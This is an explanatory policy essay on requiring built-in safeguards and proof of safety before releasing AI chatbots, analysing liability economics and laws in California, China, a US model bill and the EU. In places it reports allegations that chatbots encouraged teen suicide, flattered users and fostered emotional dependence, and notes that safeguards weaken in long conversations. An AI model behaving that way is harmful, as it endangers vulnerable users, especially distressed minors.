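# Built-in safety mechanisms and proof of safety before release in AI regulation

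## What it means to require proof of safety before release

Most products go on sale without anyone's permission, and courts and regulators step in if they hurt somebody. For a few kinds of product, including medicines and airliners, governments require the maker to provide evidence before sale that the product is safe enough. Some legislators and researchers want the same requirement for artificial intelligence. Their proposals usually require the developer to build protections into the system and to show before release that the system will not do unacceptable damage to people's bodies or minds.

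Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot that life is not worth living. The company that made the chatbot built it to help with homework, recipes and computer code, but knows that teenagers use it and that some of them are in distress. What should the company have had to show before releasing it?

Courts are already dealing with such cases. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three lawsuits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. The boy's father alleges that the chatbot's dark philosophical discussions led his son to suicide, and his case is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe separate complaints that eight state attorneys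 general brought in the same week. These are all allegations, and all were brought after the alleged harm. A rule requiring proof before release would apply earlier, when a company has a finished product but nobody has yet watched teenagers use it for months.

Lawyers use the term *ex ante* demonstration for evidence of safety that must exist before release. *Ex post* rules, such as liability, recalls and fines, apply after release or after harm. A built-in safety mechanism is a part of the system itself that prevents, detects or limits harm. In a chatbot, it could be a detector for signs of crisis, a refusal to discuss methods of suicide, or a function that stops the conversation. "Safeguard" is a broader term that also includes measures around the system, such as age checks or staff who read flagged conversations. The acceptance threshold is the highest level of remaining risk at which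 a system may be released. Much of the current debate concerns companion chatbots, which offer a continuing, human-like relationship, although teenagers confide in general-purpose chatbots too.

Mechanism and proof can come apart. A company may install a crisis detector and have no idea how many crises it misses.

### Four forms of requirement

A legislator who wants the chatbot to be safe can write the requirement in four ways, each of which gives the regulator a different job.

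| What the law demands | Example | What the regulator must be able to check |
|---|---|---|
| A named feature | The chatbot gives a crisis-line number when a user mentions suicide | Whether the feature exists and switches on when it should |
| An outcome | The chatbot encourages self-harm in no more than a stated share of conversations | How often the bad outcome happens, which takes an agreed measure and a valid test |
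| A process with documents | The company looks for risks to minors, tests for them, acts on the results and keeps records | Whether the company did the work, and whether the work was any good |
| An approval | The company may not release the chatbot until an authority accepts its evidence | Whether the evidence supports the claim, and whether it describes the product that users will get |

Regulators of older industries have faced the same choice. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018) sorts safety rules by whether they prescribe a means or an end, and by whether they address one cause of a problem or the whole problem. A duty to install a particular type of valve prescribes a means of addressing one cause. A duty to show that everyone can leave a building within a set time prescribes an end. A duty to run a safety management programme prescribes a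 means of addressing the whole problem. The framework treats permits and licences as ways to secure compliance with rules, not as a separate type of rule, which implies that regulators need some other requirement against which to judge an application. If a statute only requires an authority to make sure that chatbots are "safe", its officials must still decide whether to assess features, outcomes or processes.

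Named features are the easiest to check. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) oppose fixed rules as the main way to regulate AI, but they accept that a law might require a crisis-hotline reply when a user asks for self-harm instructions, because the risk is so well specified. Such a rule does nothing for a teenager who never mentions suicide outright, however, and it doesn't restrict what the company does before the hotline number appears, even if that takes two hundred messages.

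Outcome rules get closer to what the public cares about and let companies choose their own methods. California's AB 1064, a vetoed bill on companion chatbots for children, took this form. But someone has to measure the outcome, which can be difficult. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* gives the example of emissions limits that would require continuous monitoring of hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes. Private conversations are even more numerous and harder to inspect. Coglianese and Crum add that uniform performance tests suit general-purpose AI badly, since people use it for so many things and developers keep changing it. They make an exception for narrow uses, such as an AI-assisted braking system, which can take the same test as any other braking system. A companion chatbot for teenagers is narrower than a general-purpose model, but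 its conversations have no measure equivalent to a braking system's stopping distance.

Coglianese and Crum prefer process rules, which would require a company to identify possible harms, plan how to prevent them, check the results and revise the plan. The company would use practices such as red-teaming (testing in which people or programs try to make the system fail) and possibly outside audits. They cite evidence that this approach has worked elsewhere. Toxic air pollution fell in US states that required firms to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after food processors had to adopt safety plans. These results may not carry over to chatbots, whose harms may be harder to measure than pollution or foodborne illness. Process rules also tempt firms to complete the required steps without trying to make the product safer. Unless the law also sets a limit on acceptable risk, a company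 can complete every step, document a serious risk and release the product anyway.

Approval can be light or very heavy. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a range from disclosure to the regime for nuclear plants, where operators need a licence for each site and inspectors are almost always present. It does not say where AI belongs on that range, but it does point out that approving particular models is difficult in practice because developers make new systems by adjusting and combining old ones. A law that required fresh approval for every small change would be unworkable, while one that exempted changes too freely would let developers release an unexamined product under an old approval.

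### Before release or after harm

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a journal in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine the choice between liability and safety regulation: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each system costs to administer.

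A companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned most of this into a small model. A party spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and the accident does harm *h*. Society does best if the party minimises *x + p(x)h*, which means that it keeps spending until one more dollar on care saves exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under liability alone the party has a different sum in view:

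*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is everything the party owns. If the harm is 100, the party owns 40 and the chance of a suit is one half, the party will take only as much care as a harm of 20 would warrant.

The regulator in the model also cannot see how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard for all of them. The best it can do is require the level of care that suits the average party. Safer parties then take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Regulation therefore works better than liability if lawsuits are unlikely enough, if the parties own little enough, or if they are similar enough in how dangerous they are. In many of the cases in between, Shavell finds it best to use both, with a standard somewhat lower than a regulator would set alone and liability to make the more dangerous parties take more care than the standard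 requires.

Of the four factors, knowledge of the danger favours liability in the chatbot's case, because its maker has the model, the test results and the conversation logs, while an authority starts with none of them. But the company may know almost as little as everyone else about how months of artificial companionship affect an adolescent. Shavell extends his model to a regulator that knows something about the danger that the parties do not, and in that case a standard can correct for firms that underestimate the danger.

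OpenAI can presumably pay for one death, but it might not be able to pay for damage spread across millions of users, and a small maker of companion apps might not be able to pay even for one death. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that large firms, too, can lack the assets to compensate their victims in full. The coordinated cases in San Francisco show that families do sue after a death, but few people will sue over lost sleep, dependence on a chatbot or a slow withdrawal from friends. Such harm is hard to trace and widely dispersed, and Shavell names both as conditions in which a party may escape suit. Administrative cost counts against requiring a review before release, because the review costs money for every product, including the harmless ones.

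Liability therefore deters the worst and most visible harms somewhat, but it does very little to deter slow, common ones, which are where the case for rules before release is strongest. Shavell's result about resemblance also favours narrow rules, because one standard for all chatbots that offer companionship to minors would misjudge fewer products than one standard for all AI.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues instead that the law should pay more attention to what happens after release, because even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only when people use a system in the real world. This is a good reason to keep liability and to require post-market monitoring (collecting safety evidence after release), but a weaker reason to drop checks before release, which can still catch some harms. For example, a chatbot that gives out methods of suicide in a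 test will probably also give them to people using it at home.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is with new AI systems. If authorities or outside testers have to prove that a system is dangerous, the company can sell it when a search finds no danger. A company that has to prove its system is safe must also give reasons to think that the search would have found the danger if it existed.

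*Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) develops this second arrangement for the most powerful AI systems. The regulator names categories of risk and sets a threshold for each, and the developer must show that its activities keep each risk below the threshold. The paper's illustrative thresholds are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. These figures have no unit, and a real regulation would have to specify one, because a 1 in 100,000 chance per year is a different limit from the same chance per model.

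The developer could draw on evidence from the system's behaviour, its internal workings and its training. Wasil and colleagues add evidence about the company's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to an emergency. The developer would present all this in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They contrast their scheme with the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is voluntary and lets each company decide how much risk is tolerable. They address risks to whole societies, and none of their categories covers psychological harm to a single user. The requirement that the developer prove safety carries over easily enough to the teenager's chatbot, but the risk thresholds do not.

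Critics of such schemes say that, read literally, they ban AI, because nobody knows how to prove a large language model safe. If officials apply the law less literally, critics say, companies might submit thousands of pages that only a large compliance department could write, which would shut out small firms without making anyone safer. Or companies might prove some narrow property, such as that a model never produces a certain insult, which has little bearing on the dangers that prompted the law. Others worry that strict rules would hold back careful developers and let careless ones get ahead.

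Supporters answer that "proof" is the wrong word. They want companies to provide evidence that the remaining risk is below a threshold, much as aircraft makers do without proving that no aircraft will ever crash. This answers the literal objection but leaves a practical one, because the requirement's effect depends on the threshold and on the methods available to test against it. If the threshold is lower than any test can detect, the requirement again amounts to a ban. If it is so high that a company can meet it by reporting that "we tried to break the model for a month and found nothing serious", companies need do little that they would not have done anyway. Whether a useful threshold exists between these extremes depends on how specific the safety claim is.

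### Safe for whom, in what use, and how safe

The claim "this chatbot is safe" is too vague to test because safety depends on who uses the chatbot and how. A description of overdose symptoms may be harmless to a nurse but dangerous to a suicidal teenager. A chatbot that explains algebra for twenty minutes poses different risks from one that acts as a confidant every night for a year.

The car industry's standard for electronic systems grades each component by the severity of a possible accident, the likelihood that a failure leads to one, and the driver's ability to avoid it. *Basic safety requirements for AI risk management*, an opinion piece from the GPT-4 period, describes this method and concludes that nobody could apply it to language models, because developers did not understand well enough what the models could do. Still, the driver's ability to avoid an accident has a counterpart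 in conversation, which is the user's ability to ignore bad advice or close the window. A confident adult can do this, but a distressed fifteen-year-old may be unable to, and test results from adult volunteers will not reveal that.

Requiring proof of safety also means setting a threshold for acceptable risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls risk-based regulation incomplete if it has no measurable definition of risk, and a threshold supplies part of that definition. Choosing one is uncomfortable because even a low failure rate can cause harm at scale. If a chatbot has a million conversations a year with people in crisis and gives a dangerous reply in one of every 100,000, legislators have to decide whether ten dangerous replies a year is acceptable.

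Some thresholds are comparative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as Wasil and colleagues report, limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that the population already faces. For AI, the natural comparison is often a person who does the same task. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests human performance as a likely minimum standard where human and AI performance can both be measured objectively, as in reading medical scans, but adds that most human activities have no generally agreed measure. It is also unclear which human the teenager's chatbot should be compared with. A trained crisis counsellor would set a much higher standard than a school friend. Some users would otherwise have nobody to talk to at two in the morning, and a rule that keeps a fairly good chatbot from them also does some harm.

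Physical harm tends to leave evidence of its cause. Coglianese and Crum describe the death of a woman struck by a self-driving car in Arizona in 2018. Investigators established that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum also describe the suicide of a 14-year-old girl in 2017. In the months before her death, she had seen material about suicide and self-harm that the algorithms of several platforms recommended to her. A London coroner named social media as a contributing factor, but no log could show what she would have done without it. Coglianese and Crum concede that a precise causal link is hard to establish in any individual case.

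Even data from a large number of users is limited evidence of whether a chatbot causes harm. Unhappy teenagers may turn to chatbots more than happy ones do, so heavy use and depression can go together even if the chatbot causes none of the depression. Harm is also hard to measure. Suicides and hospital admissions can be counted, but dependence and isolation come in degrees, and people disagree about where ordinary attachment ends and harm begins. Distress is not a reliable sign of harm either, since a conversation that leaves someone in tears may have done them good.

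AI harms can go unnoticed, be hard to measure and rest on contested concepts. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) lists these features among the arguments for regulation before release, because victims cannot sue over a harm they cannot identify. The same features make safety harder to prove, since the developer must show that a harm is rare without an agreed way to measure it. Legislators can avoid this problem by writing rules about the chatbot's conduct, such as whether it encourages self-harm or claims to be human, rather than the user's state of mind. A company can test conduct before release, but it may still not know whether teenagers who talk to a well-behaved chatbot every night are better or worse off a year later.

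## Laws that require chatbots to protect users' mental and physical health

Since October 2025, California has enacted two laws on companion chatbots, and its governor has vetoed a third bill. China's government has issued national rules, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has written a model bill for US states to adopt. These five texts turn the general aim of preventing harm into duties that a company can carry out and an official can check, mostly by regulating what the chatbot does rather than how the user feels. None of them states how often a safeguard has to work.

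| Text | Main safeguards | Standard | Evidence due before release | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (2025) | Self-harm protocol with a crisis-line referral | The operator maintains a protocol | Details of the protocol on the operator's website | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more |
| California AB 1064 (vetoed 2025) | None named; the chatbot must lack six harmful behaviours | "Not foreseeably capable" of them | Nothing to file | $25,000 per violation, plus suits by injured children |
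| California SB 1119 (2026) | Crisis protocol, time limits, memory off by default, measures against 14 kinds of output | Reasonable measures | A risk assessment that the operator keeps; for some operators, an audit from 2029 | Up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one, plus suits |
| China's Interim Measures (2026) | Distress detection, contact with guardians, two-hour reminders, a mode for minors | No numerical standard for detection | A safety assessment report to the provincial regulator | Fines up to RMB 200,000 and orders to stop the service |
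| Future of Life Institute model bill (2026) | Crisis detection, refusal of self-harm content, hourly disclosure | Standards that a state agency would write | A certificate from an independent evaluator | At least $7,500 to $50,000 per violation, plus liability for any injury |

### SB 243 and the bill the governor vetoed

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, became law on 13 October 2025. It covers AI systems that answer in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it, so it may include general-purpose chatbots. It excludes customer-service bots and video-game characters that can only discuss the game.

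Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, users who express suicidal thoughts must be referred to a hotline or text line, and operators must publish the protocol's details. An official can quickly check whether an operator has met these requirements, but that check won't show whether the protocol works. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, and they must measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods", which the law doesn't define.

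Supporters of stricter rules thought SB 243 was too weak. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the advocacy groups Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project withdrew their support shortly before the bill passed, while some industry groups came to accept it as the milder alternative to AB 1064.

AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of six things. The enrolled text, which appears in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), lists them:

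- encouraging self-harm, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering therapy without professional supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in sexual interactions
- putting validation of the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety
- optimising for engagement at the expense of these protections

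CalMatters (2025) described AB 1064 as requiring companies to show that their chatbots could not foreseeably harm a child. That was the bill's aim, but it prescribed no test, filing or reviewer for showing this. Each company would have judged for itself whether its chatbot met the standard, and courts would have reviewed that judgment only after the harm, when the attorney general or a family sued.

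The word "capable" is also a problem. A language model picks its words partly at random and can be used in endlessly varied conversations, so almost any model will probably say something on the list in some conversation. The word "foreseeably" narrows this, but the bill did not settle by how much. If "foreseeably" covers every failure that a company can imagine, no chatbot passes, and according to the bill's own findings, safeguards weaken in long conversations and when users express distress indirectly. If it covers only failures that a careful company would expect after proper testing, the bill comes close to an ordinary duty of care, and the useful question is what counts as proper testing.

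Industry groups criticized this weakness. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) argued in its letter asking for a veto that companies can always foresee that some users will get around restrictions and that some children will claim to be adults. The bill partly addressed the second point, since from 2027 it would not have treated a user as a child if the company had reasonably determined otherwise. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), an analysis that sets out both sides' arguments, includes a better example from opponents. A chatbot that gives sensible weight-loss tips may help one user and encourage another's eating disorder, and it cannot tell the two apart unless the user mentions the disorder. Opponents also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, given the rule against putting a child's beliefs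 ahead of the facts.

The CCIA's claim that the bill might cover effectively all chatbots is less convincing. A system counted as a companion chatbot only if it remembered past conversations, kept up a dialogue on personal matters and asked unprompted questions about emotions. The CCIA complained that "emotion-based" had no definition and might include a bot that checks whether the user needs anything. Still, a company could have avoided the bill by stopping its chatbot from asking such questions. The letter's constitutional objection was more serious, because the US Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, and courts might also strike down a ban on chatbots for 17-year-olds.

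Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. He supported the bill's purpose but warned that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots, and said adolescents need to learn to use AI safely. The bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that it targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would have left educational tools available. Common Sense Media, the bill's sponsor, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) and promised a stronger bill in 2026. AB 1064 would have amounted to a ban if no useful chatbot could comply, but nobody could determine this because neither the bill nor its supporters had specified a test for compliance.

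### Adam's Law

Newsom had promised in his veto message to work on a new bill, and on 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025 and whose parents have sued OpenAI. According to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, the Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

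The law keeps much of AB 1064's list of harmful behaviour but changes the standard. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires an operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of output to children. Some, such as claiming to be human or expressing romantic interest, are easy to recognise, but others require judgement, such as flattery out of proportion to the context or encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A single bad reply no longer proves a violation, because a company can take reasonable measures and still fail once. This answers the objection that nobody can guarantee a language model's output. It also shifts disputes from the chatbot's behaviour to the company's effort, which is harder for outsiders to observe.

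Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot to children, the operator must write a risk assessment and take reasonable steps against any risk it finds. The assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" of four kinds of harm: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. It must also describe the methods and cite the public benchmarks the operator consulted. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify this. The rule is sensible because developers can tune a model to a test that everyone can see.

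The law sets no score that the chatbot must reach, and the operator does not have to send the assessment to anyone before release. The standard for psychological harm is severe and foreseeable harm "to a reasonable child". Under that wording, a company could argue that a reply is acceptable if it would upset most fifteen-year-olds only briefly, even though it might be dangerous to one who is already suicidal. The separate crisis rules reduce this problem for suicide and self-harm, but not for other harms, such as a child becoming isolated.

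Some of the built-in safeguards are much more precise. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child's chatbot must not send push notifications, must limit sessions to one hour and daily use to two, and must not carry memories between conversations, with an exception for older teenagers if the operator has effective controls. An inspector can measure whether a chatbot meets the time limits, but the law cites no evidence that one hour is safer than ninety minutes, and a child can switch to another company's chatbot when the time runs out. By 2028 operators must also test whether real children and parents can find and use the safety features, but they don't have to test whether using them benefits the children.

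A chatbot already on the market must be audited by 1 January 2029, and one first released after that date must be audited before release. Audits must be repeated every two years, and before any substantial modification that the operator's own assessment shows to be riskier for children. An operator that underestimates a new risk can therefore avoid the extra audit. The auditor reports whether the company has adopted and followed policies that comply with the law, and describes the tests of its safeguards. The attorney general receives a summary and can obtain the full report for cause, while the public sees only a high-level summary.

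The chaptered text contains two versions of the audit section. Only the longer one sets rules on auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. Which version applies depends on a separate law on registering AI auditors, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows was enacted on 9 September 2026. If that law takes effect by 1 January 2027, as California statutes normally do, the shorter version applies.

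Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The American Innovators Network complained that the bill would burden startups, according to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version, and the exemption spares them a large cost. But it also means that small companion-app makers go unaudited, and by Shavell's reasoning, lawsuits deter these companies least.

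Two other features of the law weaken its protection. An operator that keeps children out only has to follow the rules on checking ages and does not have to assess the risks to children. Newsom worried that AB 1064 would lead companies to exclude minors, and his new law still makes that the cheapest way to comply. SB 1119 also repeals SB 243's special duties toward known minors, including reminding them every three hours to take a break. The repeal has no separate start date, so it presumably takes effect in January 2027, six months before the replacement duties begin.

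Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, so one violation that affected 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm from failures in the crisis protocol, default settings and other safeguards, but not over a missing risk assessment.

### China's Interim Measures

China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, counts them among the first comprehensive national policies on chatbot harms. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, and they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools that don't do this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing about the draft, considered this boundary critical to how burdensome the rules would be. For example, the homework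 chatbot from the previous section may be excluded as an educational tool but lose that exclusion if a pupil starts confiding in it every night.

Providers must obtain an emergency contact or guardian's details when a user registers. If a provider discovers that a user is in extreme distress, its chatbot must produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly shows suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and promptly call the guardian or emergency contact. The December 2025 draft also required providers to hand such conversations to human operators, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, but the final Measures dropped this. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, contains only a duty to provide help or take other necessary measures.

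Article 10 of the Measures forbids providers to make addiction, psychological control or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. To prove a violation, an official would need evidence of intent, such as internal documents or training targets. Article 8 forbids pandering to users in a way that induces emotional dependence and damages their real relationships. Because this rule concerns effects, proving a violation would take evidence about users' lives as well as about the chatbot. The required reminder after every two hours of continuous use is far easier to check, but it addresses only a small part of the problem.

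Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must assess the safety of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again after major technical changes and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Repeating the assessment makes sense because the report must cover how long people use the service, how old they are and what they complain about, and a provider has no such data before launch.

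The regulator reviews the reports once a year and can order a new assessment or inspect the provider. The Measures do not require providers to wait for that review before launching a service. However, app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filings, and must refuse to list one that breaks the rules. App stores therefore control access to the market, but they check whether the assessment exists and cannot judge whether it is sound.

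The Measures also do not specify how accurate distress detection must be. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected national technical standards to fill such gaps, because numerical thresholds are poorly suited to a general regulation. The Chinese legal paper *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) describes several of the concepts as unclear and proposes a system for testing risks in advance. It also proposes considering users' mental condition when deciding who needs special protection. The Measures give special protection to minors and elderly people, so a depressed thirty-year-old gets only the general safeguards.

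Fines range from RMB 10,000 to 100,000 for serious violations or refusal to make corrections, and can reach RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) if people are physically harmed. These amounts are negligible for a large company. The regulator's power to shut down a service is a much greater threat.

### Certification before release

Of the five texts, only the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act*, the model bill of July 2026, would make a company wait for someone else's decision. It covers any chatbot open to the general public or to an audience likely to include minors. An independent evaluator, whom the state would assign, must certify that the chatbot's design and safeguards meet state standards in five categories:

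- mental health, including suicidal thoughts, eating disorders, emotional dependence and grooming
- physical harm to the user or others
- handling of minors' data
- design suited to the user's age
- financial exploitation

The evaluator must try to make the chatbot fail, in tests separate from the company's own. Testers must simulate minors of different ages and hold long conversations, including some in which the "minor" tries to get around the safeguards. The long conversations directly test for the weakness described in AB 1064's findings. Tests with simulated minors can show only how the chatbot behaves, so certification for "emotional dependence" would be based on that behavior unless the state standards also required studies with people.

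The bill leaves those standards to a state agency, which would have 180 days to write them with advice from specialists in child development, mental health and AI safety. Companies whose chatbots are already on the market would have three months to submit to an evaluation. If both periods start when the law takes effect, evaluators might have to judge chatbots before the standards are written.

The bill would require a new evaluation every year and after any substantive change, including a change to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), content policies or safety filters. But it does not define "substantive" or make an exception for urgent repairs. If a company learned that its crisis filter missed a common slang term for suicide, it might have to wait for an evaluator before adding the term, leaving users exposed to a fault it knew how to fix. A better rule might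 let companies make urgent safety repairs immediately and have an evaluator examine them soon afterwards.

Under the model bill, a developer or operator is liable for any actual injury its chatbot causes, even if it has a certificate and took all reasonable care. This is stricter than the combination of regulation and liability that Shavell favoured, in which liability allows a somewhat lower safety standard.

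### The duty to notice a suicidal user

Four of the five texts require some response to suicidal users, and their wording determines what a tester could measure. Under SB 243, the duty starts when a user "expresses" suicidal ideation. A tester can send the chatbot messages that do so and count how often a referral appears. "I want to kill myself" clearly qualifies, but two clinicians might disagree about whether a teenager who says that life is not worth living is expressing suicidal ideation. Someone has to decide how to label such messages before the test can produce a meaningful score.

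SB 1119 adds a stronger duty if the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat. The operator must then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The senators' press release describes parental notice as a requirement, but the chaptered text makes it one of two options at this stage. Because the duty depends on the operator's own determination, an operator with a poor detector has to act less often. An operator that never determines that such a threat exists has not clearly broken this clause, although it may have broken the broader duty to have a crisis protocol. China's emergency rule also depends on what the provider discovers, but a separate sentence requires providers to identify risks to users without delay, which makes it harder for them to claim they didn't know.

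The model bill requires companies to use evidence-based methods to "detect indicators" of suicidal ideation and acute risk. Because the duty is to detect, a missed crisis counts against the company. The bill makes no allowance for misses, even though every detector misses some cases.

A testable rule would have to be more specific. For example, it could require the detector to flag at least 95% of crisis conversations and no more than 1% of others, in a set of conversations that independent clinicians had labelled and the company had never seen. It would also need to specify the users' ages and languages, the share of conversations with only indirect signs, and the length of the conversations. A legislature could leave these details to a regulator or a standards body, since they sound too technical for a statute. If nobody specifies them, each company will choose the definition and the test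 that suit it.

### False alarms and misses

Even a good detector makes many mistakes if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, involve a user in crisis. Its detector flags 95% of the real crises (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99% of the other conversations (its specificity). It will catch 950 crises and miss 50, but it will also raise false alarms in 1% of the 999,000 other conversations, or 9,990.

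Out of 10,940 alerts, only 950 are real, or about 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations in crisis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alerts that are real is

*sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))*

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on *p*, the fraction of conversations that involve a crisis. If *p* were 1%, as it might be on a service for lonely people, almost half of the same detector's alerts would be real. A single accuracy requirement for all chatbots would therefore produce very different shares of real alerts across services.

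A company can make its detector more or less cautious, but reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. These settings are invented to show the trade-off for the same million conversations:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 95% | 99% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
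| 80% | 99.9% | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44% |

The right setting depends on what happens after an alert. A crisis-line number on the screen only briefly irritates a user who doesn't need it, so a company can accept tens of thousands of false alerts to miss fewer people. A mistaken call to a parent is more serious, and at the middle setting the Chinese rule could lead a provider to alarm almost 10,000 families needlessly, unless the provider checked the alerts first or waited for clearer signs. It makes sense to require high sensitivity for the referral and high specificity for contact with other people, but none of the laws sets separate figures for the two.

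Human reviewers could help filter out false alarms, but at five minutes per alert, reviewing all 10,940 alerts would take about 900 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they confirmed 90% of the real crises and 5% of the false alarms, about 500 false alarms would remain, but missed crises would rise from 50 to 145.

This arithmetic also shows that a regulator will learn little from the yearly reports under SB 243. The operator in the example would report 10,940 referrals. An operator with a much worse detector, which caught only 500 of the 1,000 crises and raised 10,440 false alarms, would report the same number. To distinguish the two operators, the state's Office of Suicide Prevention would need to know how many crises each one missed, which a count of alerts does not show. In the example, only about one in 20,000 unflagged conversations contains a missed crisis, so an inspector who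 read 10,000 of them at random would probably find none. A company can avoid this problem before release by testing on a collection with many crisis conversations, as long as these resemble what real users write.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

A detector can find suicidal users only if it scans everyone's conversations, and people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Automated scanning is less intrusive than having staff read the conversations, but if staff review every alert in the example, they will read almost 10,000 private conversations of people who were never in crisis. Checking for missed cases is even more intrusive, because inspectors would have to read conversations that gave no sign of danger.

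Special protections for children also require companies to find out which users are children. The CCIA warned that AB 1064 would lead to intrusive age checks for adults and children. SB 1119 reduces this problem by relying mainly on an age bracket that the phone's operating system or app store supplies, so the chatbot company doesn't have to collect identity documents itself. A company can also skip the age check and apply most of the child protections to everyone. That protects privacy well, but adults would face time limits meant for children.

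If a child has harmed himself or the operator has notified a parent, SB 1119 requires the operator to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years, which may later help a family or a court establish what happened. Its ban on memory between conversations exempts information needed for the child's safety. This exception is useful because a crisis can develop over weeks, and a detector without access to earlier conversations may miss it. These rules also mean that a company must keep some of the most sensitive information about a child even when its chatbot retains no ordinary details, such as the child's hobbies.

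The model bill protects privacy more strictly, but this weakens safety. It forbids companies from training on minors' conversations, and its definition of training includes evaluating the conversations to improve the system. A company that discovered its chatbot had missed a crisis could study the conversation as a safety incident but apparently could not use it to improve its crisis detector. China is less restrictive, allowing a provider to train on sensitive conversations if the user gives separate consent.

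Notifying parents is the most intrusive response and sometimes a dangerous one. A teenager may be in despair because of violence at home, or because his parents would throw him out if they learned that he was gay. SB 1119 therefore excuses the operator from notifying a parent if doing so might put the child at risk of serious harm. The operator has to judge this from a chat log, perhaps within minutes. The law also requires companies to tell children with linked accounts that a parent may hear about signs of danger. This is fair to the children, but some of them will then reveal less in their chats, which makes danger harder to detect.

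## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

California's Adam's Law and China's Measures require companies to assess their chatbots but give little detail on what a good assessment contains. The European Union has a far more detailed procedure, adapted from its rules for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI, places light duties or none on most others, and classifies a group in between as "high-risk". Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Most of the evidence is documentation that the maker wrote.

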